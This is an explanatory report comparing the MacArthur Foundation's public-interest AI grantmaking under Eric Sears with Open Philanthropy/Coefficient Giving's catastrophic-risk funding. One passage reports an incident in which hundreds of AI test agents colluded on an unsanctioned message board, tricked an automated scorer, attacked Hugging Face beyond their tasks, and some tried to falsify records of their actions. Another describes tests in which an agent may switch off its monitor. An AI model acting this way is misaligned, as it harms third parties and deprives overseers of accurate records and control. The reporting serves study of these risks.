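# Eric Sears and the MacArthur Foundation's place beside the funders of AI safety

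## Eric Sears, MacArthur and two ways of funding work on AI

Eric Sears directs Technology in the Public Interest, a grantmaking program of the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, a private foundation in Chicago. The program supports people who study how artificial intelligence (AI) affects the public and who work on the laws, tests and institutions that might restrain it. Another group of donors funds work to prevent catastrophes caused by advanced AI. Its main grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

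Public-interest AI funding consists of grants intended to make AI serve the public and to prevent or repair harm to people, especially those most exposed to it. Catastrophic-risk funding consists of grants intended to lower the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. MacArthur's program is public-interest funding and Coefficient Giving's AI grants are mostly catastrophic-risk funding, though some of the work on both sides is hard to classify.

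### Sears's route from human rights to AI

Sears worked for human rights organizations early in his career. At Amnesty International USA, in Washington, he launched and managed a campaign to reform US counterterrorism policy and helped create a crisis prevention and response program, according to his MacArthur Foundation staff profile, *Eric Sears*. He also worked in New York for Human Rights First, in its Crimes Against Humanity Program, according to a 2014 biography by Cyber Dialogue, a Canadian forum on internet policy. The biography lists him as a program officer in MacArthur's Human Rights program, where his grants supported efforts to keep the internet open and secure and to use technology to protect human rights.

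So the foundation's AI work began with someone who already ran human rights grants. The World Economic Forum's later biography, *Eric Sears*, credits him with establishing MacArthur's work on civil liberties in the digital age and on what it calls the social implications of machine intelligence.

Sears made his first public statement on AI for the foundation in *Understanding the Public Interest Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (January 2017). He wrote that AI systems were replacing or adding to human decisions in one field after another, and that nobody would deal properly with the resulting problems unless philanthropy helped. He named machine bias that falls hardest on historically disadvantaged groups, systems that people can neither understand nor hold to account, and threats to safety, security, civil rights and civil liberties. He did not mention extinction or machines beyond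 human control.

The founding of the Partnership on AI, a charity in which technology companies and outside groups discuss good practice, prompted the essay. Companies got half of its board seats. Sears took one of the others and later became vice chair. An archived board list, the Partnership on AI's *Eric Sears*, shows him alongside employees of Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, the civil liberties lawyer Carol Rose of the ACLU, and a researcher from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. MacArthur's early approach to AI therefore included talking with the companies, whatever Sears has since written about their motives.

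### The program's changing goal

The MacArthur Foundation's *New Work* describes the three modes of grantmaking it has used since 2015. Big Bets are time-limited attempts at very large problems, Enduring Commitments support causes tied to the foundation's identity, and Field Support goes to broad fields that the rest of its giving depends on. Technology in the Public Interest uses Field Support. According to the foundation's short summary of *Technology in the Public Interest*, the program funds a limited number of "anchor organizations" and special projects.

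The program adopted its first field support strategy in 2020, but the people doing the work did not think of themselves as a field. Sears and Leah Castleberry, a program officer under him, recall in *Oversight to Advance a People Centered Future with AI* that the data showed this at the time. The MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest Experts List* (2020) gives some idea of who these people were. One entry is the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, whose founding director offered to speak on mass surveillance, predictive policing, facial recognition and racial justice.

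Building a field was accordingly the aim for several years. By June 2022 the stated goal was to advance equity and justice by strengthening an "ecosystem" of people, organizations and networks that examine the social effects of technology. The MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest*, in its 2022 version, divided this into five approaches:

- supporting a wider range of organizations, from litigators to movement builders;
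- connecting them with one another;
- producing knowledge about technology's social effects;
- building the power of historically marginalized people;
- creating and enforcing norms and laws that protect human and civil rights.

The grants focused on groups led by or serving marginalized communities and usually came as general operating support, which recipients can spend as they see fit.

While he was associate director, Sears criticized his own field, writing that regulation and accountability work mainly limits what companies can do with a technology and does not produce a different one. He wanted the program to also fund "affirmative visions", meaning proposals for AI and platforms designed for the public from the start. He said he was learning from grantees including the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru.

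The present strategy is narrower. Sears, by now director, had already announced in the MacArthur Foundation's *Navigating the Rise of Advanced AI with Governance* that AI governance would take up more of the program. He and Castleberry then set out a five-year plan to strengthen democratic oversight of AI through evaluation, auditing and accountability. An AI evaluation tests how a system performs, including its safety and risks, while an AI audit checks whether a system complies with a set standard or rule. For example, measuring how often a hospital's diagnostic model misses a disease is an evaluation, and checking whether the hospital's use of the model satisfies a health regulation is an audit. Grants go to research on such methods, to law and policy, and to networks of practitioners in high-stakes sectors such as health care and education. Smaller exploratory grants cover linguistic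 diversity and the overlap of AI with national security and geopolitics.

The phrase "historically marginalized", which appeared throughout the 2022 text, is gone from the MacArthur Foundation's current *Technology in the Public Interest*, which gives more prominence to security, safety and national security. The suspicion of concentrated power remains, in nearly the same words: "Beneath the veneer of emerging technology are old stories about power." MacArthur has not said why it changed the wording. The new emphasis on testing systems for safety means that MacArthur and the catastrophic-risk donors now pay for some work that goes by the same names, but it does not by itself mean that the program has taken up those donors' concerns.

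Technology in the Public Interest was MacArthur's only AI program until 2025, when the foundation started AI Opportunity, a Big Bet on widening the range of people who create, use and benefit from AI. Mack and Sears, in *Creativity and Learning with AI*, present it as an addition to the older program, which continues. MacArthur is also part of Humanity AI, a coalition of ten US foundations launched in October 2025.

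### Where the two traditions come from

The fullest scholarly account of the catastrophic-risk donors, Campos and Schiff's book chapter *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, distinguishes a community concerned with AI ethics from one concerned with extreme risks. The ethics community grew out of older work on the ethics of engineering, computing and robots. Between about 2000 and 2020 it focused on autonomous weapons, job losses and biased algorithms, and its members still concentrate on discrimination, transparency, power and inequality. Sears's 2017 list and his background in civil liberties fit the ethics community, though this is an inference from MacArthur's own descriptions of its work.

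The extreme-risk community has a stranger history. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for AI, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to hasten the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a machine more capable than people at any mental task. Its staff then concluded that such a machine might do people great harm or even kill everyone, and in 2005 the institute turned to countering those risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study threats to human existence in general. His book *Superintelligence* brought ideas from both institutes to a wide readership. Members of the two institutes thought it extremely hard to make an artificial general intelligence share human values, and they expected AI to improve very suddenly at some point, so early technical research looked urgent.

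Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources, came into this circle in the early 2010s. Many of its members also hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. This view leads easily to concern about extinction from AI. If people who might live in future centuries count morally, and there could be enormously many of them, then even a modest cut in the chance of extinction looks very valuable. A donor who reasons this way may rank it above preventing harms that are certain but smaller.

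Campos and Schiff write that, from about 2015, influence passed from MIRI's circle to effective altruists who were less gloomy. They expected AI to improve gradually and thought the technical problems were more tractable, so it made sense to experiment on existing systems and work with companies. Leading figures included the AI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and Holden Karnofsky, who built Open Philanthropy's AI program.

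These donors have trouble knowing whether their grants work. An extinction happens once at most, so grantmakers can't learn from past cases and rely on forecasts and indirect signs. They also ask what would have happened without a grant, which adds more guesswork. The community argues over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics within the community hold that the money helped OpenAI speed up AI development and so raised the danger. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say over safety. No available measurement can show which side is right. Funders of research on biased hiring software have an easier time in one respect, because the software is in use and can be tested.

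Relations between the two communities have often been bad. In Campos and Schiff's simplified account, people on the ethics side call the extreme risks overblown and a distraction from present harms, while people on the safety side reply that a catastrophe would be far worse than those harms. Particular episodes made relations worse. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI, some prominent ethics researchers asked why he had not reacted similarly when Google pushed out Gebru two years before. Gebru, whose institute MacArthur supports, also severely criticized the campaign for a pause in AI development because it emphasized extinction.

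Campos and Schiff warn that their broad descriptions "inevitably oversimplify and mischaracterize many individuals and organizations". They list concerns that people in both communities may share, including privacy, manipulation, labor displacement, human rights and independent auditing. Auditing is now central to Sears's strategy, so a foundation's place in one tradition is poor evidence that it rejects everything in the other.

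### Open Philanthropy and its change of name

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its life, it served mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). The old name fitted less well as the organization took on more donors, and on November 18, 2025 it became Coefficient Giving. It had directed more than $4 billion since 2014, according to its press release that day (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Besides AI, its causes include global health, animal rights and the effective altruism community, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

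Open Philanthropy's AI grants go back to 2015. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which it published around the end of 2020, lists 37 grants made at least partly for AI governance. The earliest went to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The post places AI risk in Open Philanthropy's "longtermism-motivated portfolio". Its focus was "transformative AI", software that would change the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

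In the same post, Open Philanthropy explained why it turned down much governance work that others would consider plainly good. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe, for example, might lower catastrophic risk, or might push AI development to countries with weaker safety standards. Open Philanthropy called this "sign uncertainty" and illustrated it with a hypothetical $1 million grant. If the grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If there is also a 20 percent chance that it does 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 40 − 20, or 20 units, and the cost of each doubles to $50,000.

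But the list also extends beyond the catastrophic-risk tradition, with a 2016 grant to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group. Open Philanthropy said it would back work on immediate problems, by people with no interest in transformative AI, if it thought the work improved the long-run odds. The post opens with a task force on the nuclear arsenal of the collapsing Soviet Union, which the MacArthur and Carnegie foundations funded in 1991. The task force's report helped bring about the US program that dismantled more than 7,600 warheads, and Open Philanthropy offered this example as an inspiration for its own grants. MacArthur was therefore funding work to prevent a technological catastrophe long before either funder worked on AI, and it kept a Big Bet on nuclear dangers until 2023.

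### Statements, grants and outside accounts

Public statements are one of three kinds of evidence about how Sears and MacArthur relate to the catastrophic-risk donors. They explain what a funder thinks is wrong and why it thinks its money should help, but they may not address the point at issue. Sears names neither Open Philanthropy nor longtermism in his 2017 essay, in his piece on affirmative visions or in the strategy he wrote with Castleberry, so readers have to infer any contrast with them.

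Grants show a funder's priorities, since money given to one group can't go to another, but their purpose can be hard to determine. MacArthur prefers general operating support, which pays for everything a grantee does. Open Philanthropy guessed that for 11 of its 37 listed grants, less than 35 percent of the money supported AI governance.

Reporters, scholars and other funders have described both the reasons for the funding and the spending itself from the outside. They can make the comparison that Sears does not make, but they use their own categories, as Campos and Schiff admit they do.

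## What Sears and MacArthur say about companies, risk and who should be heard

Eric Sears distrusted technology companies before ChatGPT was released. Around 2021, in *Advancing Affirmative Visions of Technology Rooted in the Public Interest*, he wrote that the public could not depend on companies that pursue profit and answer mainly to investors. He also wrote that his program would favor grants for work that philanthropy had to lead because others could not do it, or would not because it was against their interests. Most of what he has published since 2023 applies these two ideas to AI.

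### Sears's statements since 2023

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (July 24, 2023) quoted Sears on Timnit Gebru and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, whose organization MacArthur also supports. Their research on racial and gender bias in facial recognition had helped persuade Amazon, IBM and other companies to pull back on the technology in 2020. Sears said they and their organizations had made "a profound impact on the A.I. field itself" and caught policymakers' attention.

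The article also covers Open Philanthropy, but it is the reporter, Kay Dervishi, and not Sears who connects it with MacArthur. She counts both funders among the "A.I. skeptics", MacArthur because it pays for studies of AI's harmful effects, and Open Philanthropy because it provided most of the money for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had recently warned of a "risk of extinction".

Sears's next statement, *Navigating the Rise of Advanced AI with Governance*, is undated but probably from early 2024. He mentions the European Union's AI Act, which negotiators agreed in December 2023, and uses the name Gemini for Google's chatbot, which was called Bard until February 2024. Sears wrote that companies moved fast and broke things because they did not yet have incentives to behave differently, and he expected regulation to supply those incentives. He thought President Biden's executive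 order of October 2023 went "a long way" toward dealing with the civil and human rights concerns that researchers and advocates had raised. But companies were spending heavily on lobbying to shape the rules, and he expected the next three to five years to be decisive.

By January 2025 Sears had turned to national security. *Prioritizing Safety and Rights in AI Technology* attacked the story of an "AI arms race" between the United States and China. He wrote that American AI executives had good reason to repeat it because they and their investors stood to profit. They were also pursuing government contracts. Armies, intelligence agencies and police were building AI into surveillance, threat assessment and warfare, although the systems can give false information. He warned that AI without oversight could erode democracy and serve authoritarian ends, and that governments might set aside the rules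 meant to prevent this. President Trump revoked Biden's order that month.

Besides biased software, Sears worries about these dangers to whole countries. In each of them, people rely on a faulty system or use a powerful one for bad ends. He does not discuss AI systems that act against the intentions of the people running them, the danger that most concerns the catastrophic-risk donors.

The strategy essay came after October 2025, since it mentions Humanity AI, which began that month. In it, Sears and Castleberry wrote that the race has no apparent end point but increases company profits. They also argued that companies present their own vision of AI as inevitable and thereby gather power "at a scale that is rarely seen in history". They therefore concluded that companies must take part in evaluations and audits, but that their incentives and behavior so far make them unsuited to establishing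 and maintaining the methods.

### Palfrey's case against the arms race

John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, makes his own argument against the arms race in Harding, Turobov and colleagues' anthology *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). The University of Cambridge's Bennett School published it on June 29, after preparing a shorter working edition for a meeting on January 13. MacArthur was already supporting work on AI governance and foreign policy at the university.

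Sears asks who profits from the arms-race story, while Palfrey is more concerned with the people whose interests it leaves out. Palfrey argues that when governments aim to win, they stop asking how AI can serve people. He expects a race to deepen inequality, speed up environmental damage and weaken collective security, while a few countries use AI to consolidate their authority. He also says the United States has an uneven record of protecting children and marginalized communities from new technology, so its legal norms alone should not guide the rest of the world.

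Palfrey also argues that countries can cooperate on AI. The G20 adopted standards on transparency, human oversight and accountability in 2019, and France and Canada led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI a year later. In February 2025 governments, companies and foundations, including MacArthur, launched Current AI, a $400 million foundation for international work. He sees another model in climate policy. After the COP26 summit, American foundations put hundreds of millions of dollars into the Global Methane Hub, which helped countries that doubted they had the technical capacity to act alone.

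His examples show that governments will agree on principles and share the cost of useful projects. It is less clear whether they would accept limits on a technology they think their security depends on. Palfrey wants cooperation among foundations to be a "blueprint for global powers", but a foundation loses little when another gets ahead of it, while a government that falls behind may fear losing a war. Nuclear arms control would be a closer precedent, but Palfrey does not draw here on MacArthur's decades of work on nuclear dangers.

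### From company profits to foundation grants

Sears never sets out his whole argument in one place. Put together from his essays, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies and their investors profit from building more powerful systems quickly, and from the belief that their country is in a race.
2. Little makes them behave differently, and they lobby over the laws that would.
3. Companies should therefore have a role in regulation and testing, but nobody should rely on them to govern themselves.
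4. Civil society, meaning researchers, advocates and other groups outside business and government, must help to shape the rules.
5. Private foundations must pay for this work, since companies have no interest in doing so.
6. The work should center the people and communities most at risk of harm.

The claims about companies are the easiest to accept. MacArthur Foundation staff make the same point on the program's strategy page, writing that AI companies are "ultimately beholden to investors, not the public". But distrust of companies could justify a stronger government regulator just as well as grants for civil society. Sears's partial answer is that the industry and Washington have grown so close that somebody needs to watch both, so he has funded the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, to look into the industry's influence inside the US government.

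A skeptic might also point out that voters choose neither foundations nor technology executives. If foundations are to correct the power of companies, their grantees have to represent the public better than the companies do. Sears seems to rely on his choice of grantees to meet this objection. He wants them to put the people most exposed to harm at the center of their work, and he wants experts from outside the usual circles. He does not explain how anyone would check that an advocacy group represents the people it speaks for.

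Sears's concern for the people most at risk probably separates him from the catastrophic-risk donors more than anything he writes about executives. When a hospital or an employer uses a biased system, some people are more exposed than others, and a funder can begin with them. Extinction would threaten everyone, so putting the most exposed people first gives a funder little guidance, and a donor who cares about future generations would say that most of the people at risk have not been born. Sears does not draw this contrast himself, but it follows from how he ranks harms.

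### How Sears treats existential risk

Sears brings up existential risk twice in his essays since 2023, both times as something that industry leaders talk about. In the early 2024 essay, he described leaders in Silicon Valley and the AI field who warned of existential risks from a technology they were "eagerly creating" and hoped to profit from. He placed their warnings among the "ideological positions" surrounding AI. In the later essay, he and Castleberry wrote that company leaders often move between the extremes of presenting AI as a "panacea" and as a threat to humanity's future.

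Neither passage contains an argument that a catastrophe is impossible or even unlikely. The comparison with "panacea" suggests a more moderate reading. Sears and Castleberry reject the idea that AI will cure everything, but they also write that AI can help solve problems and benefit society if it has strong guardrails and democratic oversight. They may likewise think talk of doom is overblown and still accept that AI could do very serious damage. In an essay on how the foundation's staff use AI, Mack and Sears noted that people feel both excitement and concern about generative AI and said that MacArthur believes "both are true", but did not say how concerned people should be.

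Sears's omissions matter more. Many warnings of extinction come from people with AI to sell, and a reader who knew the subject only from his essays would think they all do. But the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has also issued such warnings, as has Geoffrey Hinton, who gave up his job at Google. The charge of self-interest applies much less well to them, and Sears has not published a reply to their arguments.

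### Motives and independent evidence

Even when the charge is accurate, it does not settle whether the warning is true. If an executive would warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger was real, because the warning makes the product sound powerful, a listener learns nothing from hearing it. Someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent should leave it there, not lower it to zero. Executives also have a reason to keep quiet, since a frightening warning invites regulation. Either way, a listener needs evidence about the danger from other sources.

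OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, when many of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In August 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

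Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. They worked together to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small instances of this in about 7 percent of the transcripts. However, Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary for Redwood Research that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

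This is a long way from human extinction, since the agents were trying to pass a test. But it is relevant to a central premise of the extinction warnings, that AI systems may pursue a goal in ways their developers do not want and fail to prevent. Hundreds of agents did so together. The investigators established this from messages and transcripts, without relying on executives' statements about the danger, so Sears's remarks about profit give no reason to doubt it.

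One might still describe the incident in terms closer to his. Anirudh Dinesh, in Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, published in September 2026, blames a chain of poor human decisions and rejects the picture of a rogue AI that escaped. He wants people to treat AI as engineering, not mythology. He has a point, because people set the impossible tasks and connected the agents to software that let them find one another. But the agents' conduct needs explaining too, because an engineer who wanted to prevent another such attack would have to ask why so many agents joined one they knew was outside their tasks.

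The best defense of Sears is that when he writes about motives, he is asking who decides which dangers governments attend to, who tests for them and who sees the results. Those questions remain whether the danger is large or small, and the METR investigation illustrates them. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running AI models. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine, and it could redact any nonpublic information beyond the basic terms of the work. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the breach had gone, which the public would presumably want to know.

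METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and the three investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from letting outsiders in again. They wrote that this concern affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. Other evaluators are closer to the companies. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes them as professionals who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that make them, and reports that policymakers increasingly turn to these evaluators. These facts support Sears and Castleberry's view that companies should not control how evaluation works.

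The defense supports independent testing and a wider debate, which many people who fear extinction also want. But a foundation cannot use it to decide how to divide its money between, say, discrimination by medical software and the risk that people lose control of AI agents. A funder needs some view of how likely and how bad each harm is to make that choice, and Sears has not given one for catastrophic risk.

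### The case for more voices

Sears does not appear to have compared MacArthur with Open Philanthropy in any published interview, panel or podcast, or to have called for a range of philanthropic voices. The podcast TechStuff's 2026 episode on Humanity AI, *You Didn't Get a Vote on AI's Future*, featured Palfrey and Michele Jawando, who heads the Omidyar Network, another foundation in the coalition.

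Sears has argued for variety among the people who advise governments. In the January 2025 essay, Sears reported that experts from several fields had told the program that people working on AI and national security needed "a larger marketplace of ideas" to guide policy, a broader view of what counts as expertise, and participation by experts from "global majority" countries, where most of the world's people live. This argument for wider participation in policymaking would apply to a debate dominated by catastrophic-risk donors as much as to one dominated by companies, but Sears directs it at companies and governments.

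In early 2024, Sears wrote that MacArthur would "further align our grantmaking with like-minded funders". Foundations that coordinate can pay for more work and avoid duplicating it. But they do not necessarily widen the range of ideas that philanthropy supports, and they may narrow it if they all come to fund the same things.

Palfrey comes closer to arguing for many funders. In his arms-race essay, he wrote that "no single organization holds all the answers" and that foundations need partners with expertise and experience that they lack. He also wanted MacArthur to support ideas and communities that others might overlook. One could argue from this that a field should not depend on a single large donor, because that donor's blind spots would become the field's. Palfrey does not make this argument about AI safety or any particular donor. He offers cooperation among foundations as an alternative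 to rivalry among states.

Humanity AI's members have a similar emphasis. In their launch statement, which the Omidyar Network published, they invited new funders and promised to bring in "additional voices focused on the social and cultural impact of AI". The Chronicle of Philanthropy's headline, *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence*, describes the money as a way to reduce the influence of developers, not of other donors. The members' own work varies a good deal, from the Mellon Foundation's support for the humanities to the Ford Foundation's work on inequality.

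Palfrey returned to the subject on his blog on September 13, 2026, the day after leaders of three of the biggest AI companies seemed to agree that they should moderate the pace of development. In *Holding up more voices in this big week*, Palfrey (2026) called this good but not enough, and said he would take their words "with a very big grain of salt". He still called three of the ideas sound: letting outsiders verify companies' alignment mechanisms (the methods that keep an AI system to its makers' intentions), putting guardrails on technical development, and cooperating internationally, perhaps through treaties. Palfrey thus separates his doubts about a speaker's motives from his judgment of the proposal, a distinction that Sears's essays leave unclear.

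Palfrey then asked who should be heard besides Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. He first suggested Alondra Nelson, a scholar at the Institute for Advanced Study who sits on MacArthur's board. He also recommended the legal scholars Martha Minow, Urs Gasser and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, as well as Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, a group that campaigns against economic inequality caused by the technology industry. Readers sent in dozens more names. None of the people he named is best known for work on human extinction or loss of control over AI, so the group would still lean toward law, rights and economic fairness unless others added to it.

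## Where MacArthur's money goes and where it meets AI safety funding

MacArthur's AI grants also lean toward law, rights and economic fairness. How much it contributes is harder to establish, because the foundation often gives alongside other funders and the announced totals rarely list its share separately.

### Joint grants and early coalitions

Timnit Gebru's research institute, DAIR, started with $3.7 million from MacArthur, Ford, the Kapor Center, the Open Society Foundations and Rockefeller, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, which opposes harmful uses of AI and facial recognition, had received at least $1.9 million by July 2023 from MacArthur, Ford, Rockefeller, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Mozilla. The Chronicle gives only the totals. If the funders had split them equally, MacArthur would have paid $740,000 to DAIR and $380,000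 to the League, but the real shares could be quite different.

Another problem with the first coalition total is that it may not be new money. On November 1, 2023, ten foundations, including MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. They adopted five aims that Vice President Kamala Harris had set out that day, among them protecting democracy and rights, strengthening workers' position and developing international rules. In their press release, *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*, the foundations wrote that they were "collectively contributing" the money, which sounds like a new fund. But in *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* (2023), MacArthur described them as "already investing" it. Read literally, this means the whole sum was existing spending, to which the foundations added a promise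 to coordinate.

MacArthur is also a founding partner of Current AI, whose $400 million comes from the French government, several foundations, Google and Salesforce. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, described its purpose as creating "public goods" in AI, including datasets, open-source tools and ways to measure AI's social and environmental effects. The partners hope to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI*. MacArthur has not published its own share of the $400 million.

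*Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) also lists AI auditing among Current AI's focus areas, so MacArthur and Google share a fund that covers auditing. This fits Sears and Castleberry's position that companies must take part, as long as Google does not decide which methods the fund supports.

### Humanity AI and MacArthur's $10 million

Humanity AI's ten foundations committed $500 million over five years. Six of them (Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard) had also joined the 2023 initiative, so the two totals come partly from the same donors.

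Each foundation makes grants from its own budget toward the shared goals, which is called aligned grantmaking, and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a pooled fund for the members. The MacArthur Foundation announced both at the launch but didn't say how the money is split between them. The coalition works on democracy, education, the humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. Its examples for security at the launch were driverless cars and automated credit decisions, which are very different from an AI system escaping human control.

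The MacArthur Foundation then announced $10 million of its own aligned grants:

| Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | $2 million | Expanding its work on AI and national security |
| Brookings Institution | $2 million | Helping decision-makers understand AI and write policy |
| London School of Economics | $2 million | A global forum on AI and social science |
| New America | $1 million | International dialogue on AI, and work on geopolitics |
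| Pulitzer Center | $1 million | A network of journalists who report on AI's effects |
| Washington Center for Equitable Growth | $1 million | Research on AI's effects on the economy and workers |
| Data & Society Research Institute | $500,000 | Civic engagement and public conversations about AI |
| Human Rights Data Analysis Group | $500,000 | AI infrastructure for civil society |

MacArthur calls these grants "representative", but they add up to exactly $10 million, so the list is probably complete. None of the stated purposes mentions extinction, loss of control or research on making AI systems follow their developers' intentions. A general grant to Brookings or AI Now could still pay for some work on severe risks.

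The coalition itself opened a $10 million call for proposals on September 10, 2026. Humanity AI (2026) limited it to three of the five areas: education, labor and the economy, and the humanities, arts and culture. Individual grants run from $75,000 to $1 million, so the call could support between 10 and 133 projects. The people most affected by a technology must define a project's goals and lead the work. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) invites evaluations that focus on overlooked communities and audits of whether systems work as intended, but excludes projects that are mainly research. A teachers' union that wanted to audit grading software would have a much better chance than a university laboratory with a new test for deception in AI models.

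### The difference in scale

Humanity AI's ten foundations have pledged an average of $100 million a year over five years, or $10 million a year each. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, probably from September 2026. The 2025 figure is about three and a half times the coalition's yearly average. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, over ten times that average. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about 70 percent of the coalition's five-year pledge.

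These figures do not measure the same thing, however:

- Coefficient Giving counts commitments, some of which cover several years. Its $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, lasts three years and so comes to about $23 million a year.
- Its total covers technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means bringing people and organizations into the field. Humanity AI's total also covers schools, jobs and the arts.
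- Humanity AI describes its $500 million as new investment, so the members' other AI grants may come on top of it.

Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. This is different from the $1 billion for 2026, which is for AI safety alone.

Correcting for all this would narrow the gap but not close it. Even if Coefficient Giving spread its 2026 commitments evenly over three years and made no others, it would pay out over $330 million a year, more than three times the coalition's average.

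Individual grants show the difference more clearly. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that will study how to align AI systems with human intentions. It also approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. That is as much as all eight of MacArthur's aligned grants together, and Coefficient Giving approved it 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving has sped up because it thinks AI that transforms the world may arrive within a few years.

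It also reports that staff time is the main limit on its growth. If so, another few million dollars from MacArthur would add little to the laboratories that Coefficient Giving already supports, but could matter a good deal to a small group without that support. This gives MacArthur a practical reason to keep to its own field even if its staff took catastrophic risk entirely seriously, though MacArthur has not itself given this reason.

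### What the five-year strategy pays for

Technology in the Public Interest's grants for research, policy and practitioner networks depend on one another. Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which patients a doctor sees first. A research grant could pay for a way to check whether the system misjudges some groups of patients more often than others. A policy grant could support people working for a law that requires the check. A network of clinicians could then help hospitals carry it out properly.

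The MacArthur Foundation wants its grants to contribute to four outcomes: shared evaluation and auditing practices, AI laws and standards that civil society has helped shape, stronger expert networks in high-stakes sectors, and more research and journalism on AI's effects. The foundation has not quantified these outcomes, so outsiders would struggle to judge in five years whether the program had succeeded.

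Two of the aligned grants, $2 million for AI Now and $1 million for New America, fit the program's interest in national security and geopolitics. Together they account for 30 percent of the money on the list, a large share for a subject the strategy treats as exploratory. The Pulitzer Center grant fits the program's aim of more journalism.

Yet none of the eight grants has evaluation or auditing, the core of the strategy, as its stated purpose. MacArthur chose the grants to match Humanity AI's areas, which are much broader than the program's, and this may explain the gap. A grantee may also do evaluation work under a general heading. Still, the list gives little evidence that MacArthur has already moved much money into testing AI systems.

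### What each side tests for

Sears and Castleberry want evaluations and audits that prevent "real-world harms" in health care, education, finance and national security. To test a bank's lending model for discrimination, an evaluator might compare how often it turns down applicants of different races who later prove equally able to repay loans elsewhere. The evaluator would need the bank's records and some knowledge of lending law, but may not need to know how the developer trained the model.

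To test for loss of control, by contrast, an evaluator might give an AI agent a difficult task, leave it a way to switch off the software that monitors it, and see what it does. Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model could help someone do, such as make a biological weapon. For these tests, the evaluator needs access to the model itself, often before release, and preferably to records of its training. A model could pass them and still treat loan applicants unfairly, or fail them and treat applicants fairly.

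Open Philanthropy paid for several projects of the second kind before it changed its name. For example, it gave the biosecurity group SecureBio $18,548 for a dashboard of AI's biological capabilities and the researcher Daniel Kang $680,000 to study AI benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.

Some of MacArthur's grants could serve both groups. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign received $615,000 for work on "zero-knowledge proofs" for secure AI audits. These are cryptographic methods that let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A company might use one to prove that the model it sells is the one that passed an audit, without handing over the model. This would be useful whether the audit had looked for racial bias or for help with weapons. So the two groups probably overlap more in the tools and rules of auditing than in the harms auditors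 look for.

### What AI companies now let evaluators see

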